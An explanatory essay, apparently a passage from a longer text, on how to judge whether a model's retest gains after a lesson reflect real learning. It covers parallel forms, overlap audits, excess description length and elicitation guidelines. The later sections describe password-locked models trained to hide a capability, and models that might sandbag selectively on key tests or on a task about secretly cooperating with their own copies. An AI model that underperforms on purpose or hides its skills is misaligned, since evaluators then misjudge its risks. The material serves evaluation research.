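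Test developers try to control the features that make an item hard. Sommer and Arendasy call these features radicals, and call features that don't affect difficulty incidentals. Items with the same radicals but different incidentals are isomorphs, which correspond roughly to surface variants. In the right-to-left puzzles, the number of terms is probably a radical and the digits are incidentals.

Isomorphs should be equally hard, but a memorised solution method works on all of them. For three numbers, the right-to-left rule gives

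a − (b − c) = a − b + c

A model could learn the shortcut "subtract the second number and add the rest" from the lesson. It would then solve 8 @ 3 @ 2 and every other three-number puzzle without working from right to left. A four-number puzzle would reveal this. The correct value of 12 @ 7 @ 4 @ 1 is 12 − (7 − (4 − 1)), or 8, but the shortcut gives 12 − 7 + 4 + 1, or 10. Since longer puzzles are probably harder, each form needs the same number of them.

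### Why a new form may come too late for people

Arendasy and Sommer (2017), in *Reducing the effect size of the retest effect*, examined why people often still score higher on a retest when the items change. They randomly assigned 960 people to five conditions, which differed in the form of the retest and in whether the tests were fixed or adaptive. Everyone took four cognitive ability tests twice, about a month apart.

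The results fitted the idea that people learn during the first test, and changing the items on the retest can't undo that learning. Gains were substantially smaller when the first test was adaptive. When the first test was fixed, people still gained, whether the retest was adaptive or an alternate fixed form.

A model that starts each episode afresh learns nothing from the first test, so it can pick up such methods only from the lesson. The evaluator therefore has to consider how much the retest resembles both the lesson and the first test. Sommer and Arendasy recommend that practice items represent the real test without repeating its combinations of radicals. They also describe psychometrically matched items, which are equally difficult but have different radicals. These are harder to write than isomorphs, but a method learned from one is less likely to solve another.

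### One puzzle at five distances

Suppose the lesson works through 8 @ 3 @ 2 and gives the answer, 7. The retest could include the same puzzle or one of four progressively less similar puzzles. As in the first test, the prompt includes the relevant rule in one line.

| Distance from the lesson | Retest item | Answer | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 8 @ 3 @ 2 | 7 | The model can use the lesson on this item, perhaps by copying |
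| Reworded | What number does 8 @ 3 @ 2 stand for? | 7 | It can do so when the wording changes, perhaps still by copying |
| New numbers | 12 @ 7 @ 4 | 9 | It can repeat a method or recipe on puzzles of this type |
| New setting | A ledger writes "less" between amounts, and clerks start with the last two. How many sacks are 12 less 7 less 4? | 9 | It can use the method outside the original notation |
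| New format | Which equals 12 @ 7 @ 4: (12 − 7) − 4, 12 − (7 − 4) or 7 − (12 − 4)? | The second | It can use the rule without having to calculate a number |

The recipe for three numbers would also work on the ledger, so some ledger items should have four amounts. The last item has three options, so a model that guesses will be right a third of the time. At each distance, the evaluator should therefore subtract the score the model gets on items of the same kind without the lesson.

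Suppose the lesson raises scores by 45 points on identical puzzles, 30 on puzzles with new numbers and 12 on the ledger version. Then about 15 of the 45 points depend on having seen the particular puzzles, another 18 depend on the familiar notation, and only the remaining 12 carry over to the new setting.

The amount of text changed is a poor guide to these distances. Lin cites a test of whether a model can tell what a character in a story believes. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when the story placed an object *on* a box instead of *in* it. Lin takes this as a sign that the model relied on superficial cues. But anyone can see an object on top of a box, so the new word probably changed the reasoning the question required. The altered question may be a good test of understanding, but it isn't a surface variant of the original.

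### Generating items from templates

Writing hundreds of items by hand is slow, so test developers use automatic item generation. In the most common approach, an author writes a template with slots, and a program fills them. For the puzzles, the template could be a @ b @ c. The program draws three numbers, computes the correct answer as a − (b − c), and rejects draws where c is larger than b, because a negative number inside the brackets might make the puzzle harder.

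Item writers can predict how hard an item will be from their own judgement or from a tested theory. Sommer and Arendasy report that experts' predictions correlate with measured difficulty at 0.10 or less in some cases and up to 0.80 in others. Experts have particular trouble predicting the difficulty of items they can't solve. Predictions from theory-based designs usually correlate with measured difficulty at 0.70 to 0.90. Even so, developers often discard 10 to 30% of generated items after trying them on people.

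Templates can also produce wrong answer keys. Once the program has filled in the values, a formula may return a negative number of sweets or a fractional number of children. If the story is ambiguous, the formula covers only one reading. Wrong keys can distort gains as well as scores, as one did in EducationQ's question about a salesman's commission. A second program that solves the finished item independently will catch some of these errors, but someone still has to read a sample.

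Items from one template also share quirks. For example, if the program rejects every draw where c is larger than b, the answer is never larger than the first number. A model could use this pattern to rule out wrong answers without learning the rule. Sommer and Arendasy add that a leaked template compromises every item made from it. In an evaluation of a model, a lesson that works through several items from a template can leak the template.

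### Generating items with language models

A language model can write variants that templates would not cover, but it may accidentally change the problem. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used a language model to expand 100 school mathematics problems into 4,473 altered tests. The alterations included paraphrases, spelling errors, new layouts and irrelevant sentences, each at five levels of severity. For most kinds of alteration, a language model checked that the new text still implied the original, and a language-model judge checked that the problem was still intact.

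The generator did not always make as large a change as the prompt requested. Golsefid therefore measured the change afterwards, for most kinds of alteration with

change = 1 − 2M / T

The change between two texts is 1 − 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the combined length of the texts. For example, changing 8 @ 3 @ 2 to 9 @ 3 @ 2 leaves eight of the nine characters in place, so the change is 1 − 16/18, or about 0.11. If the prompt asked for level 3 but the text reached only level 2, the test counted as level 2.

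This measure is reproducible, but it captures wording, not difficulty. Replacing "in" with "on" would barely change it. An evaluator should also avoid using the same model to write the items, check them and take the test. If that model misreads a sentence, it may write a wrong answer key, approve it and then score a point for giving the same wrong answer.

### Checking and correcting the difficulty

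The simplest check is to give the model both forms without the lesson. Suppose it scores 40% on form A and 46% on form B. If each form has 200 puzzles and the model answers each one once, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Running every puzzle 25 times reduces the standard error to about one point or less. More runs are enough here because the evaluator is comparing only these two sets of puzzles.

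The cold scores show whether the forms are equal at the model's present ability, but a lesson may raise that ability. The evaluator should therefore also calibrate the forms on several reference models, from weak ones to ones that can already do the task. If the forms are parallel, each reference model should score about the same on both. If strong models score 90% on form A and 75% on form B, form B contains some much harder items, and the evaluator can swap items between the forms. The reference models should come from different developers, because models with similar training may share the same weaknesses.

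Researchers who test people counterbalance the order of the forms, so that half the participants take form A first and the other half take form B first. When a model starts each episode with no memory of earlier ones, the order can't affect its answers, so counterbalancing only requires running both forms with and without the lesson.

| Form | Without the lesson | With the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 55% |
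| B | 46% | 60% |

Testing with form A before teaching and form B after gives an apparent gain of 20 points, and the reverse order gives 9. Their average, 14.5, is also the average of the gains within each form (15 and 14), because the difference in difficulty between the forms cancels out.

If the evaluator has already used form A for the first test and form B for the retest, she can subtract the six-point difference between the cold scores and report a gain of 14 points. Subtraction works less well near the top of the scale. If the retest score on form B were 97%, she would estimate 91% for form A, although even an easier form can't add six points to a score that is already close to 100%. She should make the correction in log-odds instead:

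L(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

L(corrected score) = L(retest on B) − [L(cold on B) − L(cold on A)]

This gives 96% for form A. With a retest score of 60%, both methods give 54%. The formula treats the puzzles within a form as about equally hard, so it suits small corrections better than large ones.

### Difficulty for people and for models

Published tests often come with forms that psychologists have matched by testing thousands of people, but those forms may not be parallel for a language model. Lin asks for evidence of measurement invariance before anyone compares people with models. Measurement invariance means that a test relates scores to the underlying skill in the same way in both groups. Comparing different models may require this evidence too.

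Models can react strongly to features that people would hardly notice. Lin cites a study in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically when "Case 1" was replaced with "(A)". Golsefid cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the formatting shifted accuracy on a single task by up to 76 points. An evaluator who treated such a feature as an incidental could produce two forms that were parallel for people but very unequal for a model.

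Even changing the numbers in a word problem can change its difficulty, which complicated the best-known study of altered test items. For GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. The 25 models they tested consistently did worse on the new versions, with accuracy falling by up to 15%. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer reduced accuracy by up to 65%. The researchers argued that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

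Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. For each question, they measured the total size of its numbers as

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

A question containing 20 and 5 has γ = 2, while one containing 200 and 50 has γ = 4. They retested 20 of the open models and fitted a statistical model to each one's answers:

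log-odds(correct) = template difficulty + β × variant + δ × γ

The term "variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version. If the two sets are equally hard for a model after allowing for the size of the numbers, β should be close to zero.

Without the term for number size, β differed significantly from zero in only eight of the 20 models. If none had really changed, we would expect about one such result by chance. Adding the term made the effect nonsignificant for four of the eight. So the new numbers, which were supposed to be incidental, acted as a radical for some models.

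Two forms can also be parallel under some conditions but not others. Phi-2, a small model, did significantly worse on the new versions when it wrote solutions in ordinary language. When it wrote Python code and left the arithmetic to a program, neither the new versions nor the larger numbers had a significant effect. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Phi-2's main weakness was arithmetic. For Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, they found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data, but these two models did significantly worse only under the original prompt format.

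The other 12 models may not have performed equally well on both sets, even though their differences were not statistically significant. If a model answers about 80% of the 100 original questions correctly, that score has a standard error of up to four points, so the study could have missed modest declines. All 20 models were also fairly old and had fewer than 30 billion weights.

### Altered tests in 2026

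More recent models lose much less accuracy when the names and numbers change. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 randomly sampled new versions from GSM-Symbolic and their originals. When it reasoned in ordinary language, the model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the new versions. It solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the new version in five.

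If all 23 changes were independent, a split as uneven as 18 to 5 would occur by chance about once in a hundred experiments. But the 1,000 pairs come from at most 100 templates, and a single awkward template can account for several of the 18 failures, so the evidence for a real decline is weaker than this calculation suggests.

Some failures may come from the test item rather than the model. On one template, Haiku answered about 162 in every version, whether it wrote ordinary text or code, while the answer key listed 342. Kutakh attributes this to a basic misunderstanding by the model. A wrong key or an ambiguous story would produce the same pattern, so the item needs a manual check before it is counted as a model error.

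Golsefid's altered tests came from the same 100 problems. Golsefid looked for the lowest level of each kind of alteration at which a model's accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. The stronger of the four models handled paraphrases, spelling errors and new layouts well. Extra text caused GPT-4o mini, but not Gemini 2.5 Flash, to fall below the threshold. Conflicting instructions caused all four models to fall below it. A prompt with conflicting instructions also requires the model to decide which one to follow, so it is not a parallel version of the original problem.

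Harder problems and stranger alterations still cause large losses. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) covers 13 transformations of problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The models handled semantic substitutions relatively well, but the open models did worse when the text was distorted or encoded visually, and some scored zero. The average loss across all transformations was 53% for Nemotron-7B, 47% for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 52% for Claude Opus 4.6. The failures include refusals, so these figures don't measure mathematical ability alone.

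Changing the names and numbers in simple math problems probably produces a test form of nearly equal difficulty for a strong model. But the new form provides little evidence about whether a lesson taught the model a general skill or only a fixed procedure.

### New items from the same source

Training can raise a model's scores on unseen items without improving the wider skill. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* using semantic duplicates. These are training items that look different from a test item but have the same underlying task or solution, so learning to solve one is enough to solve the other.

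The researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion weights, on exact copies or semantic duplicates of half a test. They then tested it on both halves and on a related test as a control.

| Test and training material | Before | Half used in training | Other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories), exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
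| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| MBPP (short Python tasks), exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on both halves. From those scores alone, an evaluator could rightly conclude that remembered answers contributed little, but could not tell whether the model had become better at reasoning or had learned how MuSR stories work. The same problem limits Wang and Heckel's comparison of two halves of MATH-500.

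The result on the related test for MuSR is inconclusive because Olmo 3 scored little better than chance, so even a real improvement might not have shown. For MBPP, by contrast, semantic duplicates also raised the score on the related test by almost 12 points. On a third test, a set of logic puzzles, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version lowered accuracy by almost nine points.

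Fine-tuning on non-duplicate texts on similar topics produced no comparable gains. A retest should therefore include some items from a different source, and the model's score on them before teaching should be well above chance and well below the maximum.

### Searching for overlap between lesson and retest

The teaching material may contain some of the second form, however carefully an evaluator builds that form. An overlap audit checks for this by comparing the teaching material with the test. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) carried out a thorough audit before fine-tuning a Qwen model on command-line tasks, comparing 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 sets of benchmarks.

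The first check was for exact matches. A program converted all text to lower case, removed punctuation and looked for identical full texts and identical runs of 13 or 14 words or numbers. It found none.

The next stage looked for near duplicates. One measure compared runs of five words or numbers:

J = runs that appear in both texts / distinct runs that appear in either

The highest value for any pair was 0.006, on a scale where 1 means that both texts contain the same runs. A second measure, which gave more weight to rare words, had a highest value of 0.083. A third search, which kept mathematical symbols, found 405 pairs that shared a run of eight symbols or words, but many of these shared runs could be common formulas.

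Finally, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared the meaning of the full descriptions in the 190 pairs that ranked highest in these searches. It checked for copies, paraphrases and problems that differed only in their names. It flagged none, so Zou and colleagues kept all the tasks.

The stages have to be used together because some of them miss surface variants. Suppose the lesson says "Work out 12 @ 7 @ 4 from right to left" and the retest says "Work out 9 @ 5 @ 2 from right to left". Without the @ signs, each sentence has nine words and numbers, too few for a run of 13. They also share no run of five, so J is zero. Comparing individual words would probably find the pair, and a reviewer could then see that both puzzles are solved the same way.

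The audit could still have missed duplicates. The program chose only 190 of the almost five million possible pairs for the language model to read, based on their shared words and symbols, so two versions of the same problem in entirely different words might never have reached it. The researchers also compared only the task descriptions, not the 2,852 recorded solutions on which they trained the Qwen model, and they could not check the texts from Qwen's original training.

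Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many semantic duplicates of test items the usual screening methods miss. They searched Olmo 3's training data for texts with meanings similar to the test items and asked a language model which ones were duplicates. They found duplicates for at least 76% of the problems in the programming test CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP. When they applied published screening methods to these duplicates, the best single method removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicate pairs, and all the methods together removed 10.9%. For MBPP, the combined figure was 0.6%. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that removing exact copies can also leave solution fragments, discussions and synthetic examples that point to the answers.

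A match between a test item and web text can also be a false alarm. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes a search for 13-word sequences that appear both in web text and in any of 303,139 items from 12 tests. In nine of the tests, fewer than 0.3% of items had a match. The other three had more, but those matches were in background passages that also appear on educational websites, and they did not reveal answers.

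Even one copied puzzle is worth removing from a lesson in a prompt, but audits of training material may tolerate more overlap. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes an audit that blocks training material only when at least 10% of it matches a test exactly or at least 20% matches closely. An exact-match rate of 9% produces a warning, and the audit does not check for matches in meaning.

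A lesson with six worked puzzles and a retest with 400 make only 2,400 pairs, so the evaluator can compare the solution methods in every pair, not just in those that share words. If a program generated the puzzles, it can also record the template and numbers behind each one. The evaluator can then count how many retest items share a template with the lesson and report the scores on those items separately.

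## Does a retest gain reveal a hidden capability or create a new one?

If the audit finds no overlap and the model scores 15 points higher after the lesson on a new form of equal difficulty, copied answers can't explain the gain. The model may already have been able to calculate from right to left and only needed a clearer request, or it may have learned the rule from the lesson.

The difference matters most when the skill is dangerous. A user may need very little effort to bring out a skill the model already has, but teaching it a missing one takes suitable material and often a lot of training. Some evaluators would still count the gain either way, because they want to know what people could do with the model.

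### Which gains count?

In March 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published elicitation guidelines for measuring what people could get from a model with plausible improvements after its original training. For example, a thief could train a stolen model further, and users of a popular model will try many different prompts. An evaluator with this aim needs an upper bound, so she should count any gain that a real user could reproduce, including gains from format familiarity.

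Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation. The best result a team of testers gets from the model limits what people who might misuse it could get only if the testers have at least as much labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any lone terrorist, but they don't outmatch everyone who works on open models, although they can read the methods those people publish.

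Other evaluators want to measure the skill itself. They need a score that predicts how the model will do on other problems of the same kind, so only gains on unseen items matter to them.

| Source of the gain | Could a real user reproduce it? | Does it appear on unseen items? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction on how to write the answer | Yes, by adding a line to the prompt | Yes, if they use the same format |
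| A test answer copied from the lesson | Only if the user already has the answer | No |
| A test answer memorised in the original training | Yes, for that item | No |
| A method learned from the lesson | Yes, with the same lesson | Yes |

An evaluator who wants an upper bound should count the whole gain from learning the answer format. The format errors wouldn't have mattered to many users, since a person can find the 7 in a full sentence. An evaluator who wants to measure the skill should also prefer the retest score. But as with the pupils who read from right to left, she shouldn't report the gain as growth in ability, even though it appears on unseen items.

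The two evaluators differ more sharply over memorised answers. Suppose a test asks how to make a certain toxic compound, and the model has memorised a recipe from a web page. If an evaluator wants to know whether users could get that recipe, the test should find the memorised answer. But that answer is little evidence of whether the model could work out how to make a different compound.

METR's test tasks stand in for a much wider range of work, so its guidelines exclude a task if memorisation has significantly raised the score on it. To establish memorisation, the evaluator should look for long verbatim quotations, copies of the solution in the training data, or a model that reasons badly but still scores well. A surprisingly high score is not sufficient evidence on its own.

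### Counting the bits a model had to learn

Neither way of counting gains shows whether the model had the capability before the lesson. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) approaches that question by measuring how much information a model takes from its training examples. The method applies to further training, not to lessons in a prompt.

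They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and the same training questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, in a code that uses short messages for answers the model considers likely. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, sending it takes log₂(1/p) bits, so an answer with a probability of 1/8 takes three bits and one with a probability of 1/2 takes one. After each answer, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way. As the model improves, the answers take fewer bits to send. Statisticians call this prequential, or predictive sequential, coding.

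The total cost includes uncertainty that training never removes. Donoway and colleagues therefore subtract what the same number of new answers would cost under the final model. The remainder is the excess description length, or EDL:

EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n × L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on answer yᵢ to question xᵢ just before it trains on that pair, and n is the number of training questions. θ* is the model at the end of training, and L_test is its average loss per answer on new questions.

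Suppose two models train on four puzzles each. Both start by giving the correct answer a probability of 1/8, and both end with an average loss of half a bit on new puzzles, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.7. Suppose also that the loss on each training answer equals the loss on a typical new answer at that stage. The table gives the loss on each answer and the EDL per puzzle if training had stopped at that point.

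| Puzzle | Model A, cost in bits | Model A, EDL per puzzle | Model B, cost in bits | Model B, EDL per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.50 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.75 |

Model A's answers take a total of 4.5 bits to encode, so its EDL is 4.5 − 4 × 0.5, or 2.5 bits. Model B's take 9 bits, so its EDL is 7 bits. Tests before and after training would show the same gain for both models, but Model B needed almost three times as much information to achieve it.

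Donoway and colleagues expect elicitation to look like Model A. The total EDL is small relative to the improvement, and the EDL per example falls as the training set grows, because the model learns nearly everything from the first examples. One example can be enough if the model only has to choose among rules it already has. Suppose it has eight candidate rules, each of which gives a different answer to a puzzle. Sending the correct answer takes three bits, and that answer identifies the rule to use on every later puzzle.

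Teaching a skill with many separate parts should look more like Model B. If a task consists of K facts, and each training example shows one of them at random, a simplified calculation in the same paper gives

EDL / n = (KΔ / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)]

where Δ is the number of bits the model saves on a question once it knows the relevant fact. The EDL per example rises until n is about 1.79 times K and then falls. For a hundred facts, the peak comes after about 179 examples, when the model has met roughly 83 of them.

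### Random labels and answer formats

If the training answers are random, the EDL should be close to zero. With four equally likely options, Alice needs two bits to send each answer, so she needs 200 bits for a hundred answers. After training, she would still need 200 bits to send a hundred new random answers. The model may memorise the training answers, but this doesn't reduce the bits needed to send them, because Alice sends each one before the model has trained on it. Memorising them doesn't help with the new answers either, because the new answers are unrelated to the old ones.

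The calculation assumes that the model already knows the four options. If it doesn't, it can learn them even from random answers, much as Min and colleagues' models learned from randomly labelled examples in a prompt, and the EDL would be a little above zero. A run with random answers could therefore serve as sham teaching for this measure, because the model can learn only the format from it.

When a training set contains both format and skill, the format shows up first. Suppose the format initially adds two bits to each answer's description length and takes ten examples to learn, while the skill initially adds four bits and takes a thousand. If both amounts fall linearly, the EDL per example changes as follows.

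| Training examples | Bits from format | Bits from skill | EDL per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 70 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 5,000 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The format causes a brief early peak. It fades because the later examples add nothing about the format, so its share per example keeps shrinking. (The main text of the paper describes a fall followed by a rise, and the appendix describes a rise, a possible plateau and a fall. With these numbers, they are parts of the same curve.)

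An evaluator who stopped at 70 examples would see the falling curve that is supposed to indicate elicitation, even though the model would have learned only 7% of the skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer, or teaching the format separately beforehand.

### What the experiments found

The same paper summarises companion experiments with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion weights, on arithmetic and reasoning tasks. As the training set grew, the EDL per token fell steadily when the models already had the skill, but rose at first when they had to learn it. Randomly shuffling the answers brought the EDL per token close to zero.

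The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then trained it on the target task. After the first lesson, training on the target task showed the elicitation pattern instead of the teaching pattern and needed roughly a tenth to a hundredth as much information. The researchers had taught the skill themselves, so they knew the model had it before the second round of training.

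*Bits That Count* reports the same patterns for reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In elicitation, a few bits in a single example were often enough to achieve a large part of the model's best performance. Teaching took orders of magnitude more information to reach a comparable level.

Limiting how many weights can change also limits the information that training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights recovered 95%. Even at 32 bits each, a hundred weights hold no more than 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. Most of the information the improved model used for the task must therefore have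 already been in the other weights.

However, a short paragraph is more than long enough to state the right-to-left rule. If a model had never encountered that rule but could infer it from one worked puzzle, its EDL curve would fall from the start, as it would if the model already knew the rule. EDL measures how much information a model needed to be given, and a simple rule contains little information even when it is new to the model. The measure should therefore work better for broad skills, such as translating a language, than for anything an evaluator could explain in a sentence.

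The opposite error can also occur, because EDL depends on the training procedure. With a very low learning rate, the model changes little after each example, so the answers take many bits to encode for longer, and EDL can rise even though the model had the skill from the beginning. Donoway and colleagues advise keeping the procedure fixed when comparing models or tasks. They also assume that the training and test questions come from the same source and that training improves the model on average. If the model overfits its training examples, EDL can be negative.

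EDL also measures only how well the model predicts answers, not how it arrives at them. A model that picked up a superficial pattern could have the same EDL as one that learned the method, if the pattern also worked on the test questions. The analysis covers supervised fine-tuning and would need further work to apply to reinforcement learning, including the random-reward experiments.

### Models with a capability that researchers hid

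The intervention on multiplication worked because the researchers knew what the model could do beforehand. Password-locked models offer the same advantage. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes how to build one from a strong model and a weak one.

The training set of *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) includes each problem twice, once with the password and an answer from the strong model, and once without the password and with an answer from the weak model. The default password is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" and appears both before and after the problem. In 80% of the weak examples, the prompt contains a wrong password, such as "Swordfish are the best fish," so the model has to learn to respond to the correct password rather than to any out-of-place sentence.

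An evaluator who doesn't use the password sees a weak model. She can then apply her elicitation methods and calculate how much of the hidden capability they recover:

share recovered = (score after elicitation − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If the model scores 10% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% after training on a few worked solutions, the training has recovered 80% of the gap. The worked solutions may also have taught the model something. To check, the evaluator could train the weak model on the same solutions. If its score rose only from 10% to 12%, nearly all of the 40-point gain would be elicitation.

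A few high-quality demonstrations were often enough to recover the full capability. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some with a different password. Reinforcement learning often worked even when the researchers had no demonstrations and could only score the model's answers. They warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable without good demonstrations, which might be unavailable when a model's hidden skill exceeds that of the people demonstrating the task.

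*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) introduced a new way of training such models and compared several elicitation methods on them. According to the researchers' summary, fine-tuning worked best. Giving examples in the prompt and prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's answer, both worked moderately well. Activation steering, which changes the numbers inside the model as it runs, was not effective. An evaluator who can only write prompts may therefore miss a skill that further training would bring out.

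It is unclear how far these results apply to capabilities that nobody hid on purpose. The lock was recently added to a model that could already do the task, so a small amount of training may undo it. A skill that a model acquired in its original training but has never used to answer questions might be harder to reach. It might also be easier, because no training has pushed the model away from using it.

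Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, could also differ from a password lock. The lock affects every problem of a certain kind, so training on a few of them weakens it on all of them. Redwood Research points out that a model might sandbag only on the most important tests. It would then behave normally in most training, so there would be no underperformance to correct there.

### Separating development tasks from test tasks

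Evaluators testing a model before release have no password to confirm whether it has a hidden skill. They look for such skills by trying different prompts, tools and training, all of which they can overfit to the tasks they use. METR's guidelines therefore divide the tasks into a development set, which evaluators may use to improve their methods, and a test set for the final score. Whether evaluators may correct a failure on the test set depends on its cause.

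| Kind of failure | Example | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a program cuts off the instructions | Correct it | Correct it, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult concept | Try to correct it | Leave it |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Correct it, or decide to treat it as spurious | Leave it, unless treated as spurious |

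Whether a failure is spurious or real depends on how widely its correction works. Telling the model today's date could help with almost any task, so a failure for lack of the date is spurious. If a hint helps with only one task, a model that fails without it has really failed. The guidelines therefore allow generous help with format but require skill to carry over from the development tasks to the test tasks.

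Counting spurious failures as successes can overstate what a model can do. Suppose it passes 50 of 100 test tasks and refuses another 20. If the evaluator counts the refusals as successes, the score is 70%. If she removes the refusals with a little training and the model then solves half of those tasks, the score is 60%. The 70% score is defensible as an upper bound, but 60% is a better estimate of the skill.

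METR also recommends several checks. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set suggests that the evaluators have tuned their methods too closely to the development tasks. Scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on repeated runs of a task may mean that the instructions are ambiguous or that a lucky guess earns a high score. An outside reviewer can read the transcripts to confirm that each failure is in the right category. METR had not run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

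*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out a checklist that the institute's research teams use. Before the main experiment, the teams establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must account for differences between the training and test tasks and keep test material out of the training. They also report methods that didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat them. The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

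The protocol also relates each gain to the people who could reproduce it, who differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Anyone can reproduce a gain that comes from a single sentence in the prompt, but a gain that needs several copies of a model working together matters mainly for people who can build and pay for such a system. An upper bound for well-funded groups may therefore be far too high for an amateur.

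Redwood Research describes a difficulty with keeping the development tasks separate from the test tasks. If the two sets closely resemble each other, the training may teach the skill instead of revealing it. If they don't, the training may not affect the behaviour that lowers the model's test score. Suppose an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to each set. The model sandbags on only one task, which tests whether it will secretly cooperate with other copies of itself. If that task is assigned to the test set, the training can't correct the sandbagging, and the low score looks like a lack of skill.

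### When the retest score doesn't rise

A flat retest score may mean only that the lesson was unsuitable. Human demonstrations show a model how people do a task, which may be a poor way for a model to do it. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, on which AI agents check their score about eight times as often as people do. A model that learned to imitate people might do worse than before. Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, but it can't help if none of the model's attempts succeeds.

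Chance also matters, as it did in the OLMo-2 runs. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* reports tasks on which results fall into two groups depending on the random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. That work concerns training in general, but the same problem could affect elicitation. If a method reveals a capability in a quarter of runs, a single run has a 75% chance of missing it, and ten independent runs have about a 6% chance of all missing it.

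A lesson can also help and harm at once. If it teaches the right-to-left rule but leads the model to write long explanations that the scoring program can't parse, the two effects may cancel out in the score, and an evaluator would have to read the answers to detect them.

Sandbagging is the hardest of these possibilities to exclude. Redwood Research suggests looking for indirect signs, such as a score well below the trend set by earlier models, or success on hard problems but failure on easy ones. These signs only help if the evaluator can predict how well an honest model would do. For an unusual skill, such as evading a program that monitors the model's internal activity, nobody may know what score to expect.

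METR asks evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, not to prove that no method could raise the score, since another team trying a hundred strategies might find one that works. Ideally, a second team should then try to improve the result. METR also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model, where the correct result is known. If the procedure recovers the locked skill, a flat score on the real model is better evidence that the model lacks the skill, at least when the skill wouldn't be hidden more deeply than a password hides it.
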